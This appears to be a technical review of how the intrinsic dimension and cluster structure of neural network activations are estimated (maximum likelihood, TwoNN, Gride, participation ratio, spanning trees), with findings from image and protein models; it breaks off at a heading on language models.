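# Intrinsic dimension and cluster separation in neural activations: how they are measured and what they show

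## Activation clouds and the questions asked of their shape

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation vector, and a vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 coordinates. To understand a network, researchers run many inputs through it, record each input's vector at a given layer, and study the shape of the resulting set of points, called the activation cloud. They ask how many dimensions the cloud has, how much it bends, and whether it falls into separate groups. They disagree about how much they can learn about the network's computation from the answers.

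Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, write the cloud as a matrix with one row for each input and one column for each neuron. They treat this matrix as a random part of a much larger one that nobody can observe. Neuroscientists are missing both rows and columns, because they test only some of the possible inputs and record from only some of the cells in a brain region. Researchers who study an artificial network can read every neuron in a layer, but they still have only a sample of the possible inputs. Any statement about the shape of the cloud is therefore an inference from a sample of its rows.

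### How researchers collect a cloud

Image models produce one vector per layer for each image. Language models split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produce a vector for every token at every layer, so researchers must choose which vectors to analyze. They usually choose those of the last token in the prompt. Language models typically compute the vector at each position from that position and the ones before it, so the vector at the last position can carry information about the whole prompt. The model also predicts the next token from it, which is why *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) analyzes only that position.

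Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, followed this recipe with three language models and 10,000 prompts from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so each of their clouds has 10,000 points in 4,096 coordinates. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) used Qwen3-14B, a model with 40 layers and 5,120 coordinates per vector. The experimenters switched off the model's thinking mode so that its habits of phrasing would not affect the geometry, and they kept only the items that the model answered correctly. This filter is reasonable, but it limits the cloud to the model's successes, and if one kind of task is harder than another, it also changes the mix of inputs.

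Some researchers take many vectors from each prompt instead. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) studies the cloud that all the tokens of a single prompt form at a layer. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) pools the vectors of up to 30 generated tokens for each of 50 grade-school mathematics questions. That gives up to 1,500 points per layer, but they come from only 50 questions, and a vector's nearest neighbour may well be the vector for the previous token of the same answer.

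A cloud with one vector per prompt shows how a model places different texts relative to one another, while a cloud with one vector per token shows, at least in part, how a single text unfolds. The two can behave differently in the same network. Schulte and Rügamer measured the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of last tokens from different prompts and found it roughly constant across layers, at around 0.2 for two of their models and 0.8 for the third. Earlier work had found that the cosine similarity of tokens within one prompt rises through the layers of Llama, a model from the same family.

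### Manifolds and dimension

A circle drawn on a sheet of paper has ambient dimension 2, because the paper has two coordinates. Its intrinsic dimension is 1, because one number, the angle, fixes the position of a point on the circle. More generally, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, define a manifold as a smooth object in which d coordinates are enough to describe the surroundings of every point, and d is then its intrinsic dimension. Seen closely enough, a piece of a circle looks like a short straight line and a piece of a sphere looks like a flat disc.

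The circle has one intrinsic dimension but spans two linear directions. Principal component analysis, the most familiar tool in this field, finds the straight direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. For points spread evenly around a circle, the first two of these directions, or principal components, each carry half of the variance, so counting components gives 2 although the intrinsic dimension is 1. The gap can be arbitrarily large. The curve with coordinates (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos kt, sin kt) depends on a single number, t, but its variance is spread evenly over 2k directions. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux describe a family of "deformed spheres" that have d intrinsic dimensions but cannot fit into a flat space with fewer than 2d dimensions.

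Researchers can narrow the gap by applying the analysis to small neighbourhoods, where a manifold is nearly flat. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) does this for token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent the entries of a model's vocabulary. It takes the 1,200 nearest neighbours of each embedding and counts the components needed for 95% of the variance. The count depends on both the number of neighbours and the variance threshold, so the paper treats only relative values as meaningful.

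### One manifold or several

The manifold hypothesis holds that high-dimensional data such as images and text lie on or near a manifold of much lower intrinsic dimension. In the strict form given by Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, the data distribution puts all its probability on the manifold. The hypothesis is therefore about the distribution, from which any dataset is a finite sample. The number of examples needed to recover a structure grows exponentially with the dimension, so a low intrinsic dimension would explain why networks can learn from far fewer examples than the number of pixels would suggest.

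In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) propose that image data lie on several disconnected manifolds whose intrinsic dimensions may differ. They find a single manifold implausible because it would have the same dimension everywhere, while a handwritten 1 probably varies in fewer ways than a handwritten 8. Any 2 can also be deformed into any other 2 through a series of legible 2s, but the path from a 2 to an 8 passes through shapes that are neither.

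Brown and colleagues tested indirectly whether image data form disconnected pieces. An image generator that maps a connected region of random noise through a continuous function can only produce a connected set, so if the data are in separate pieces, it must also produce images in the gaps that belong to none of them. They trained a separate generator for each class, with the same total computation as a single generator for all classes, and compared image quality on a scale where lower is better. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, the score improved from 19.1 to 13.5. Splitting the data into random groups gave 23.7, so the extra parameters of the separate generators do not explain the gain. The evidence from other datasets was weaker. On photographs of house numbers, the random split did slightly better than the split by class, with wide error bars. On CIFAR-100, a set of small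 photographs in 100 classes, the split by class did much worse than a single generator, which the researchers attributed to having too few images per class. Estimates of intrinsic dimension varied between classes in every dataset except the house numbers.

All of this concerns pixels, and an activation cloud need not have the same structure. The structure is less settled for language models. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) briefly reviews the dispute, in which several groups report low intrinsic dimension and locally linear structure, while critics think that stratified manifolds, made of pieces with different dimensions, describe the representations better than one smooth manifold does. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025) describes the 32,016 token embeddings of Llemma-7B, a language model for mathematics, as a stratified manifold whose pieces have dimension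 at most 14 in a space of 4,096 coordinates. Most of the tokens have one dimension at small distances around the token and another at larger distances, so the dimension at a point depends on the scale of measurement.

### Distances in many dimensions

Most of the measurements rely on distances between points, which behave differently in many dimensions than in two. The squared distance between two points is a sum with one term for each coordinate. If the m coordinates are independent and identically distributed, the average of that sum grows in proportion to m, but its standard deviation grows only like √m. The typical distance therefore grows like √m, while its spread approaches a constant. *Local Cluster Cardinality Estimation for Adaptive Mean Shift* (2025) proves that the gap between the distances to the nearest and farthest neighbours also approaches a constant, which depends on the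 number of points. So the gap relative to the nearest distance shrinks like 1/√m, the rate derived in *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024).

Two points drawn from a standard Gaussian (a bell curve in each coordinate separately) are on average about 2.3 apart in 3 dimensions and about 24.5 apart in 300, and the standard deviation of the distance is close to 1 in both cases. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, drew 10,000 such distances in 300 dimensions and found none below 20. Every point in 300 dimensions still has a nearest neighbour, but a little noise is enough to change which point it is.

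Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved the classic result on this concentration of distances in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* If the variance of the distance, divided by the square of its mean, goes to zero as dimensions are added, then the ratio of the farthest to the nearest distance goes to 1. Independent coordinates satisfy this condition, and so do some strongly correlated ones. In their simulation with a million uniformly scattered points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far as the nearest in one dimension, but only about four times as far in 20 dimensions.

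They also simulated an exception, generating every point from two random numbers and writing it out in up to 100 coordinates, so that all the points lay on a plane. The ratio stayed at its value for two-dimensional data however many coordinates they added. The contrast between near and far neighbours therefore depends on the intrinsic dimension rather than the ambient dimension, which makes it possible to estimate intrinsic dimension from neighbour distances. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, later proved the converse theorem and applied it to data in which a set of hidden factors drives the coordinates, where nearest neighbours can remain meaningful in arbitrarily many dimensions. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) contains examples where a noisy point's nearest neighbour is still very probably the true one even as the relative gap goes to zero.

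Real activation clouds lie somewhere between these cases. Nielsen and colleagues ran 50,000 short passages from each of three text collections through five language models and compared the last-token vectors of the last layer. For the model Pythia and passages from books, every distance exceeded 15 and only two fell below 20, so the distances did concentrate, though less tightly than in the Gaussian example. They also found hubs, points that are among the ten nearest neighbours of at least a hundred others. The passages around a hub were unrelated to it in meaning, so a researcher who infers similarity from such neighbourhoods will sometimes mistake noise for similarity. The model itself predicts the next token by comparing a passage's vector with the entries of its vocabulary, using an operation other than Euclidean distance. Nielsen and colleagues proved that this operation is free of concentration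 unless the model gives all tokens nearly equal probability. Since the analyst constructs neighbourhoods from distances between passages, which the model does not use to pick its next token, separate evidence is needed to show that they matter to the network.

### Clusters and linear probes

A cluster is a group of points that lie closer to one another than to the rest. Researchers either start from labels they already have, such as the topic of each prompt, and measure how far apart the labelled groups are, or they let an algorithm look for groups without labels. Many also look for groups by eye in two-dimensional maps made with t-SNE or UMAP. Beyer and colleagues identify clustered data as another exception to concentration. A point inside a tight cluster is nearer to that cluster than to any other, even when its single nearest neighbour within the cluster means little.

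A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict a label from activation vectors by finding a flat boundary with one label on each side. Chun and colleagues cite work in which probes on the middle layers of language models reliably distinguish harmful content from harmless content. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. A boundary can also exist by chance. In 5,120 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any 5,121 points under any assignment of two labels, even a random one, so only accuracy on inputs held out of training is evidence that the probe has found real structure.

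### Two readings of the measurements

On one reading, the computational one, the shape of the cloud records how the network processes its inputs. Chun and colleagues point to findings that dimension tends to fall from stage to stage in image networks and in the visual cortex, and that this makes groups easier to separate with a flat boundary. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect meaningful shapes. They argue that a model may represent a feature as a manifold, and that cosine similarity can then encode the length of the shortest path along it, so that closeness in the cloud would correspond to closeness between concepts. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that reasoning organises itself into low-dimensional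 manifolds. It reports that intrinsic dimension drops quickly through the layers, often to below ten, across model families and sizes, while the dimension of the vocabulary embeddings stays close to the ambient one. However, its clouds consist of successive states along a generated text, and such a path may look low-dimensional whatever the model is doing. That could explain the low values, but would not by itself explain the drop from layer to layer.

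The other reading is that the measured shape is mostly an artefact of the estimator, the sample or the choice of inputs. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the common estimators do not track the intrinsic dimension of a network's representations even in relative terms. Chun and colleagues show that a popular measure of linear dimension is heavily biased when there are few inputs. The choice of inputs can also introduce a confound, a property that varies with the label. For example, if all the prompts that call for one kind of reasoning share a layout, a probe may detect the layout instead of the reasoning, as *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* concludes.

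Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of vocabulary embeddings can differ widely. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* puts it near the ambient dimension, in the thousands for models of current size, while *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* puts it at 14 or less. The papers use different models and methods, so each figure may be a correct output of its own procedure, but the two can hardly both describe vocabulary embeddings in general.

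If the shape reflects the network's processing, a measurement of it should hold up when researchers change the sample or the estimator, vanish in a null comparison (the same measurement on data known to lack the structure, such as shuffled labels), and be related to the network's output. If the shape is an artefact, the measurement should change with the procedure. An intermediate outcome is also possible. Schulte and Rügamer reject the estimates as measurements of intrinsic dimension, but they accept that similar patterns recur in independently trained networks. They suspect that the estimates capture a different real property, which is how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions.

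## How intrinsic dimension is estimated

If inputs spread smoothly along a curve, halving the radius of a small ball around a point on the curve halves the probability that a new input lands inside. On a surface, the probability falls to a quarter, and on a d-dimensional manifold it falls to 1/2ᵈ of its previous value. The pointwise dimension measures how quickly the probability falls as the ball shrinks. Schulte and Rügamer define it as the limit of log P(r) / log r as r goes to zero, where P(r) is the probability that an input lands inside a ball of radius r. On a surface, P(r) is close to c·r² for some constant c, so the quotient is close to 2 + log c / log r. The second term vanishes as the ball shrinks, because log r goes to minus infinity.

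Mathematicians also use other definitions, such as the box-counting dimension, which is based on how many boxes of side r it takes to cover a set. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025) explains that the common definitions all give the same number on a smooth manifold. It also points out that a dataset has no intrinsic dimension of its own. A sufficiently twisted curve can pass through any finite set of points, so the points alone cannot rule out dimension 1. Researchers have to infer the dimension of the underlying set from balls around the points that are large enough to contain some neighbours.

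The inference works only if there is a limit to how sharply the set can bend. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux cite a theorem that applies to manifolds of finite extent and bounded curvature. It states that for the best possible estimator, the worst-case probability of getting the dimension wrong falls exponentially as the number of points grows.

Estimators of the pointwise dimension d compare the number of neighbours a point has within two radii. If the density is constant, the expected number of neighbours grows by a factor of (b/a)ᵈ between radius a and radius b. A researcher can fix the radii and count the neighbours, or fix the numbers of neighbours and measure the radii. The most common estimators in work on neural networks fix the numbers of neighbours, which keeps the neighbourhoods small where the points are dense.

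### The maximum-likelihood estimator

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) models the points near a given point x as a Poisson process, in which points fall independently at a constant average density. Let d be the intrinsic dimension and T₁, …, Tₖ the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours. Given Tₖ, each of the k − 1 nearer neighbours is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius Tₖ around x. A ball with a fraction u of that radius has a fraction uᵈ of the volume, so a nearer neighbour lies within distance u·Tₖ of x with probability uᵈ. Its distance as a fraction of Tₖ therefore has density d·uᵈ⁻¹ at u.

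Writing uⱼ for Tⱼ/Tₖ, the log-likelihood of the observed distances is (k − 1) log d + (d − 1) Σ log uⱼ. It peaks where its derivative, (k − 1)/d + Σ log uⱼ, equals zero. Solving for d gives the estimate at x:

d = (k − 1) / Σ log(Tₖ/Tⱼ), with the sum running over the k − 1 nearer neighbours.

For four neighbours at distances 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, the three logarithms add up to 0.38, so the estimate is 3/0.38, or 7.9. Multiplying every distance by ten would not change the estimate. It also does not depend on the density of points, as long as the density is even across the neighbourhood.

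An estimate from a single point is noisy. Levina and Bickel give its variance as about d²/(k − 3), so with k = 20 neighbours the standard deviation is about 24% of the true dimension d. They therefore average the estimates over all points, and then over values of k from 10 to 20.

A plain average tends to overestimate the dimension, because a point whose neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance has a sum of logarithms close to zero and therefore a very large estimate. The expected result is too high by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2), an increase of about 6% for 20 neighbours and 100% for three. With two neighbours the expected value is infinite. Levina and Bickel mention that dividing by k − 2 instead of k − 1 would remove the bias. MacKay and Ghahramani, in a 2005 comment on the paper, proposed averaging the inverses of the estimates and inverting the result. This is equivalent to pooling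 the log ratios from all the points and dividing once at the end, which also gives the maximum likelihood estimate if the points all share one dimension and are treated as independent observations. Schulte and Rügamer describe this method as the usual practice.

Using more neighbours (a larger k) gives a steadier estimate, but they come from a larger ball, where the density is less likely to be constant and the manifold is less likely to be nearly flat.

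### TwoNN

Facco, d’Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, keep the ball as small as possible. Their estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its first and second neighbours, and in particular the neighbour ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the density is constant out to the second neighbour, the distribution of μ depends on nothing but d. The argument has four steps:

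1. Grow a ball around the point until it meets the first neighbour. If there are on average ρ points per unit of volume, the volume V₁ of this ball follows an exponential distribution with rate ρ, so it exceeds v with probability e^(−ρv).
2. Keep growing the ball until it meets the second neighbour. The volume V₂ of the added shell has the same distribution and is independent of V₁, because in a Poisson process the contents of one region have no bearing on those of another.
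3. The quotient V₂/V₁ exceeds any number R with probability 1/(1 + R). The density cancels, since doubling it would halve both volumes on average.
4. In d dimensions V₁ is proportional to r₁ᵈ and V₂ to r₂ᵈ − r₁ᵈ, so V₂/V₁ equals μᵈ − 1. The neighbour ratio therefore exceeds a value m exactly when V₂/V₁ exceeds mᵈ − 1, which happens with probability 1/mᵈ.

This is the Pareto law with exponent d, so log μ exceeds t with probability e^(−dt). That makes log μ an exponential variable with mean 1/d. The natural estimate of d is therefore the inverse of the mean of log μ, which equals the maximum-likelihood estimate with k = 2 and MacKay and Ghahramani's averaging.

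Under this law, the median neighbour ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface, 1.07 in ten dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred. Distances concentrate in high dimensions, so the estimate depends on tiny differences between them.

For example, five points might have neighbour ratios of 1.05, 1.10, 1.02, 1.20 and 1.08. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.049, 0.095, 0.020, 0.182 and 0.077. Their mean is 0.0846, and the estimated dimension is the inverse of that mean, 11.8. Deleting the ratio 1.20 lowers the mean to 0.0602 and raises the estimate to 16.6. Averaging the inverses of the five logarithms instead would give 20.0, and the ratio 1.02 would contribute half of the sum.

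Five points are far too few, because with n independent ratios the relative error is about 1/√n, or roughly 45% for five points and 1% for 10,000. Ratios in a real cloud are not quite independent, because several points can share a neighbour. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) report in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* that thinning a sample to remove shared neighbours makes little difference to the estimates. With several thousand points, random error is therefore a smaller worry than a failure of the assumptions.

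### Why TwoNN discards the largest ratios

The original TwoNN estimates d from the slope of a fitted line instead of from the mean. By the Pareto law, the share of ratios above m should be 1/mᵈ, so minus the logarithm of that share should equal d·log m. Facco and colleagues sort the N ratios and plot −log(1 − i/N) against the logarithm of the ith smallest. If the assumptions hold, the points lie on a straight line through the origin with slope d. Facco and colleagues fit this line to only the smallest 90% of the ratios.

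A very large ratio usually comes from a place where the density is not constant. A point in a sparse region may have one close neighbor and no others for a long way. Two near-duplicate inputs produce the same pattern. Such points can dominate the result. Adding one ratio of 100 to the five in the example would lower the inverse mean from 11.8 to 1.2.

Facco and colleagues demonstrated the problem on three artificial datasets of 2,500 points each. One had a true dimension of 20 and heavy tails, meaning that some points lay extremely far from the centre. Fitting the line to all the ratios gave an estimate of 6.05, and discarding the top tenth raised it to 22.16. Discarding the top tenth made little difference on the other two datasets, whose points were evenly spread. The estimate went from 14.09 to 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces were joined to remove its edges, and stayed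 at 2.01 for a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions.

Discarding large ratios is safe only with the line fit. Deleting the top tenth and taking the inverse mean of the rest gives an estimate about 34% too high, even on data that follow the Pareto law perfectly, because every sample from that law should contain some large ratios. The line fit avoids this bias because the discarded points still count in N, so the remaining points stay on the same line. In the five-point example, fitting a line to the four smallest ratios gives 14.2, while their inverse mean gives 16.6.

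The plot can also reveal a problem with the method that the estimated dimension alone would not. *The intrinsic dimension of protein sequence evolution* applied TwoNN to a family of proteins, using a distance measure that cannot exceed 1. This upper limit distorted the ratios, and the plot came out as a curve that no straight line would fit, though software would still have returned a slope.

### Gride

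Because TwoNN uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, it measures the cloud at the shortest distances available, where noise matters most. Denti and colleagues illustrate this with a noisy spiral in three dimensions. The spiral is a one-dimensional curve, but TwoNN estimates its dimension as 2.99. Their estimator, Gride (generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator), can use any two neighbours instead of the first and second.

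The derivation uses the same kind of argument about volumes. Given the distance r_b to the bth neighbour, the b − 1 nearer neighbours fall uniformly in the ball of radius r_b. The fraction of the ball's volume within r_a, the distance to the ath neighbour, is (r_a/r_b)ᵈ, and it follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b − a. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) gives the resulting density for the ratio r_b/r_a. With a = 1 and b = 2, it reduces to TwoNN's Pareto law. For most other pairs, the likelihood has no closed-form maximum, so the best d has to be found numerically.

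The expected log ratio of the distances to the a-th and b-th neighbours is [1/a + 1/(a + 1) + … + 1/(b − 1)]/d. It is 0.83/d for the second and fourth neighbours and 0.70/d for the 32nd and 64th. When b = 2a, it approaches (log 2)/d as a grows, because a ball with twice as many neighbours has about twice the volume and hence 2^(1/d) times the radius. The log ratio also varies much less for distant neighbours, with a standard deviation of about 18% of its mean for the 32nd and 64th, compared with 100% for the first and second.

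Using farther neighbours shows how the estimate changes with scale. A set with a single clear dimension should give roughly the same value over a range of scales. Facco and colleagues vary the scale in TwoNN by thinning the sample, which moves the remaining points' neighbours farther away. For their language models, Schulte and Rügamer computed Gride for six pairs of neighbours, from the first and second up to the 32nd and 64th, and plotted the six estimates and their average. The separate estimates matter because an average of 10 could come from six values near 10 or from a steady decline from 16 to 4, and only the former would suggest a single dimension.

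### The participation ratio

The participation ratio differs from these estimators in that it measures how evenly the cloud's variance is spread across its principal components. It is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the covariance matrix are the variances along those components. For example, eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 36/18 = 2.

Chun and colleagues describe the participation ratio as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it equals D. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the number of nonzero eigenvalues to D + 1 but barely changes the participation ratio. They cite earlier work in which a number of leading components equal to the participation ratio typically explains 70–80% of the variance.

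The soft count has the advantage of needing no threshold. Binnie and colleagues list several rules researchers use to decide which eigenvalues are large enough to count, and these rules can disagree even on the simple example. Counting the eigenvalues above the average, which is 2 here, gives 1, while counting those above a tenth of the largest gives 3.

The participation ratio depends on centring, which means first subtracting each neuron's average activation. Suppose the cloud with eigenvalues 4, 1 and 1 lies 10 units from the origin along its longest direction. Without centring, the squared offset adds 100 to the first eigenvalue, and the participation ratio drops from 2 to 1.04, although the cloud's shape has not changed. Chun and colleagues warn that another common step, subtracting the average over neurons for each input, generally gives yet another result.

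### Why the two kinds of estimate disagree

The participation ratio indicates how many linear directions carry most of the variance in the whole cloud of activations, which matters for linear probes and anything else that reads the activations linearly. Nearest-neighbour estimators estimate how many independent directions the data vary in around a point. Either number can be larger than the other.

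Curvature tends to push both the participation ratio and a count of principal components above the intrinsic dimension. The participation ratio is 2 for the circle and 2k for the curve of sines and cosines described earlier. TwoNN should still return about 1 for a random sample from that curve if the sample is dense enough for a point's nearest neighbours to lie along the curve rather than across a fold.

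Unequal variances can push the participation ratio below the intrinsic dimension. A Gaussian cloud with variances 4, 1 and 1 has an intrinsic dimension of 3 but a participation ratio of 2. Levina and Bickel drew points from a five-dimensional Gaussian and gradually raised the correlation between every pair of coordinates, which stretches the cloud along one direction. Their estimate of intrinsic dimension stayed near 5 until the correlation was very close to 1. The participation ratio falls much sooner. At a correlation of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a participation ratio of 2.5.

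Separate clusters have a similar effect. Suppose two equally large groups of points are Gaussian clouds in ten dimensions, each with a variance of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 20 units apart. The gap between the centres adds 100 to the variance along one direction, so the participation ratio of the combined cloud is about 1.2. A nearest-neighbour estimator would give roughly 10, because each point's neighbours all belong to its own group. A low participation ratio can therefore result from a large distance between groups, even when the points within each group vary in many directions.

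The two approaches agree in small, nearly flat neighbourhoods, where evenly spread points give d equal eigenvalues and therefore a participation ratio of d. Chun and colleagues offer a local version of their measure that gives more weight to points near a chosen location. Readers of a paper that reports a layer's "dimension" need to know whether the measure was linear or based on neighbours, and at what scale, because one can fall from layer to layer without the other falling.

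### The correlation dimension

The correlation dimension method counts the points within fixed radii. For each radius r, C(r) is the share of all pairs of points that lie closer together than r, which estimates the average of P(r) over the cloud. On a d-dimensional manifold, C(r) should therefore grow like rᵈ at small radii, so the slope of log C(r) against log r at those radii estimates d. Dense regions contribute more to C(r) than sparse ones because the average is taken over the points of the cloud.

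The difficulty is choosing the range of radii over which to measure the slope. Levina and Bickel compared the correlation dimension with their own maximum-likelihood estimate on 1,000 points from a Swiss roll, repeated many times. The correlation dimension averaged 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.24, and the maximum-likelihood estimate averaged 2.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02. On 481 video frames of a rotating hand, the correlation dimension plot had two straight stretches, with a slope of 19.7 at small radii and 3.9 at larger radii. They would normally have used the slope at small radii, but they rejected 19.7 as clearly unreasonable because the hand moved along a one-dimensional path. Researchers can't rule out a slope this way for an activation cloud, because they don't know in advance what dimension to expect.

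### Spanning trees and the evenly spaced helix

A minimum spanning tree is the shortest network of straight edges that connects all the points of a cloud. Its total length grows with the number of points n at a rate that depends on the cloud's dimension d. In a d-dimensional region of fixed size, neighbouring points are about n^(−1/d) apart, and the tree has n − 1 edges, so its length grows roughly as n^(1 − 1/d). To estimate d, a researcher takes subsamples of increasing size, computes the tree for each, and plots the logarithm of the length against log n. If the slope is m, the estimate is 1/(1 − m), so a slope of 0 gives dimension 1 (a curve) and a slope of 0.5 gives dimension 2 (a surface).

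In *IDEST*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) apply this estimator to image models trained without labels. They prefer it to the nearest-neighbour methods partly because it relies on weaker assumptions. The proof that it converges to the true dimension, which they take from Costa and Hero, requires a manifold of finite extent and a bounded density, but does not need the density to be constant around each point. In high dimensions, however, the estimate is very sensitive to the slope. A slope of 0.98 corresponds to 50 dimensions and 0.99 to 100, so an error of 0.01 in the slope can double the estimate.

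Mordacq and colleagues illustrate the difference with a helix, a one-dimensional curve shaped like a coiled spring. They applied each estimator to evenly spaced points along the helix, increasing the number of points up to 200. The tree estimator converged to the correct value of 1. The maximum-likelihood estimator did not, and TwoNN diverged to infinity.

This happens because every point except the two at the ends has one neighbour on each side at exactly the same distance, so its neighbour ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0. Only the end points contribute, with ratios close to 2. The mean log ratio is therefore about 2 log 2 / n, and its inverse grows in proportion to the number of points, so the estimate gets worse with more data, reaching about 144 for 200 points. The maximum-likelihood estimator does better because it also uses farther neighbours, whose distances grow as they should on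 a curve. On an evenly spaced straight line, 20 neighbours give an estimate of 1.2 for every point away from the ends. Even spacing is not a problem for the tree method, because a tree that joins the points in order can never be longer than the helix. The tree's length levels off as points are added, so the slope goes to 0 and the estimate goes to 1.

Even spacing breaks the assumption that the points fall independently. The nearest-neighbour estimators infer the dimension from how irregular the spacing is, so they overestimate the dimension when something else makes the spacing regular. Mordacq and colleagues argue that training without labels can introduce a similar dependence, since many of its objectives are designed to spread the activation vectors out. States recorded at equal steps along a smooth path would resemble the helix even more closely. Prompts drawn at random from a large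 collection are less likely to produce such regularity, unless the network spaces their vectors evenly.

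## The case that dimension reveals stages of processing

When researchers apply these estimators layer by layer, they often find that the estimated dimension rises over the early or middle layers, peaks, and then falls. Some read this hump as a record of computation, in which the network first expands its inputs into many independent features and then compresses them into the few it needs.

### Image classifiers

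In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) ran TwoNN on AlexNet, eight versions of VGG and five of ResNet, all trained to classify ImageNet photographs into about 1,000 categories. They recorded activations for 500 images from each of the seven largest categories, estimated the dimension separately for each category, and averaged the results. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the average rose to between 100 and 120 at 20–40% of the network's depth and then fell towards the output. The rise was weaker in AlexNet. The peak values are lower bounds, because TwoNN tends to underestimate dimensions above about 20 at these sample sizes.

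For the last hidden layer, Ansuini and colleagues used about 2,000 training images from all the categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, in layers of 512 to 4,096 neurons. Networks with lower estimates made fewer mistakes on test images. The correlation between the estimate and the top-5 error (how often the true category is missing from a network's five best guesses) was 0.94 across all 14 networks and 0.99 among the ResNets. The deeper ResNets had lower estimates even though their last hidden layers were wider, so layer width doesn't explain the pattern. They suggest that the estimate could indicate how well a network generalises when no separate test images are available. But 14 networks from three families are a small sample, and depth may lower both the error and the estimate without one causing the other.

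Their controls are the stronger part of the case. A VGG-16 with random weights had a flat profile, so the hump comes from training. In the trained VGG-16, the estimate kept rising after the number of neurons per layer started to fall, so the hump doesn't simply follow layer size. They also trained a small network on MNIST digits with randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. The network fitted its training set perfectly, but the estimate grew in the second half of the layers, almost to the number of output neurons, whereas it fell steadily with the correct labels.

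Unlike the TwoNN estimate, the number of principal components needed for 90% of the variance had a similar profile across layers in trained and untrained networks. It was also much higher. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, it was about 200, while the TwoNN estimate was 18. Ansuini and colleagues also generated Gaussian points with the same covariance as that layer's activations. TwoNN gave a far higher dimension for these points, and the estimate grew with the sample size, while the estimate for the real activations stayed stable. Ansuini and colleagues conclude that the activations lie on curved manifolds. The comparison rules out a single Gaussian cloud, but a set of flat pieces pointing in different directions could also produce a low TwoNN estimate and a high number of principal components.

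### Why the estimate rises at first

Ansuini and colleagues suspected that the early rise comes from features that dominate the input but are unrelated to its category, such as overall brightness. Their small MNIST network had no early rise, so they tried to create one. They brightened each image by a random amount between 0 and 100, applied equally to all its pixels. This stretched the cloud of images along one direction and lowered the estimated dimension of the input from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the altered images classified about 98% correctly, and the dimension now rose and then fell across its layers. They interpreted this as the early layers discarding the brightness differences, which brings out the other ways the digits vary.

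But random brightness cannot have lowered the true dimension of the images, because they still vary in all the ways they did before. The estimate fell because brightness now accounted for much of the distance between images. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) contains a similar argument. Multiplying one coordinate of a manifold by a large factor lowers the measured dimension to one, although the true dimension is unchanged. In that paper's artificial data, the estimate fell steadily with depth, without an early rise. The early rise may therefore show that a network rescales its inputs, which is a real processing step, but not that it adds dimensions.

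### Transformers for proteins and images

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied two kinds of transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The protein models were trained to fill in missing amino acids, and the image models to predict the next pixel. The researchers averaged each input's vectors over its positions. In the protein models, the TwoNN estimate peaked at 20 to 32 in the first third of the layers, dropped to between 5 and 7, and rose again near the output. In the two larger image models, it peaked at about 30, fell to 22 at 40% of the depth, then rose to a second, shallower peak.

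To find out where the models represent meaning, Valeriani and colleagues checked how often an input's nearest neighbours share its label. For proteins, they counted neighbours from the same superfamily, a group with a common ancestor and similar structures, and left out close relatives. The share was about 0.8 in the low-dimensional layers but 0.4 in the last hidden layer. In the largest image model, the share of neighbours from the same category peaked at 0.35, again where the dimension reached its minimum. Valeriani and colleagues conclude that the models expand the data, compress it into an abstract form, and then decode it to reconstruct the input.

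### The high-dimensional phase in language models

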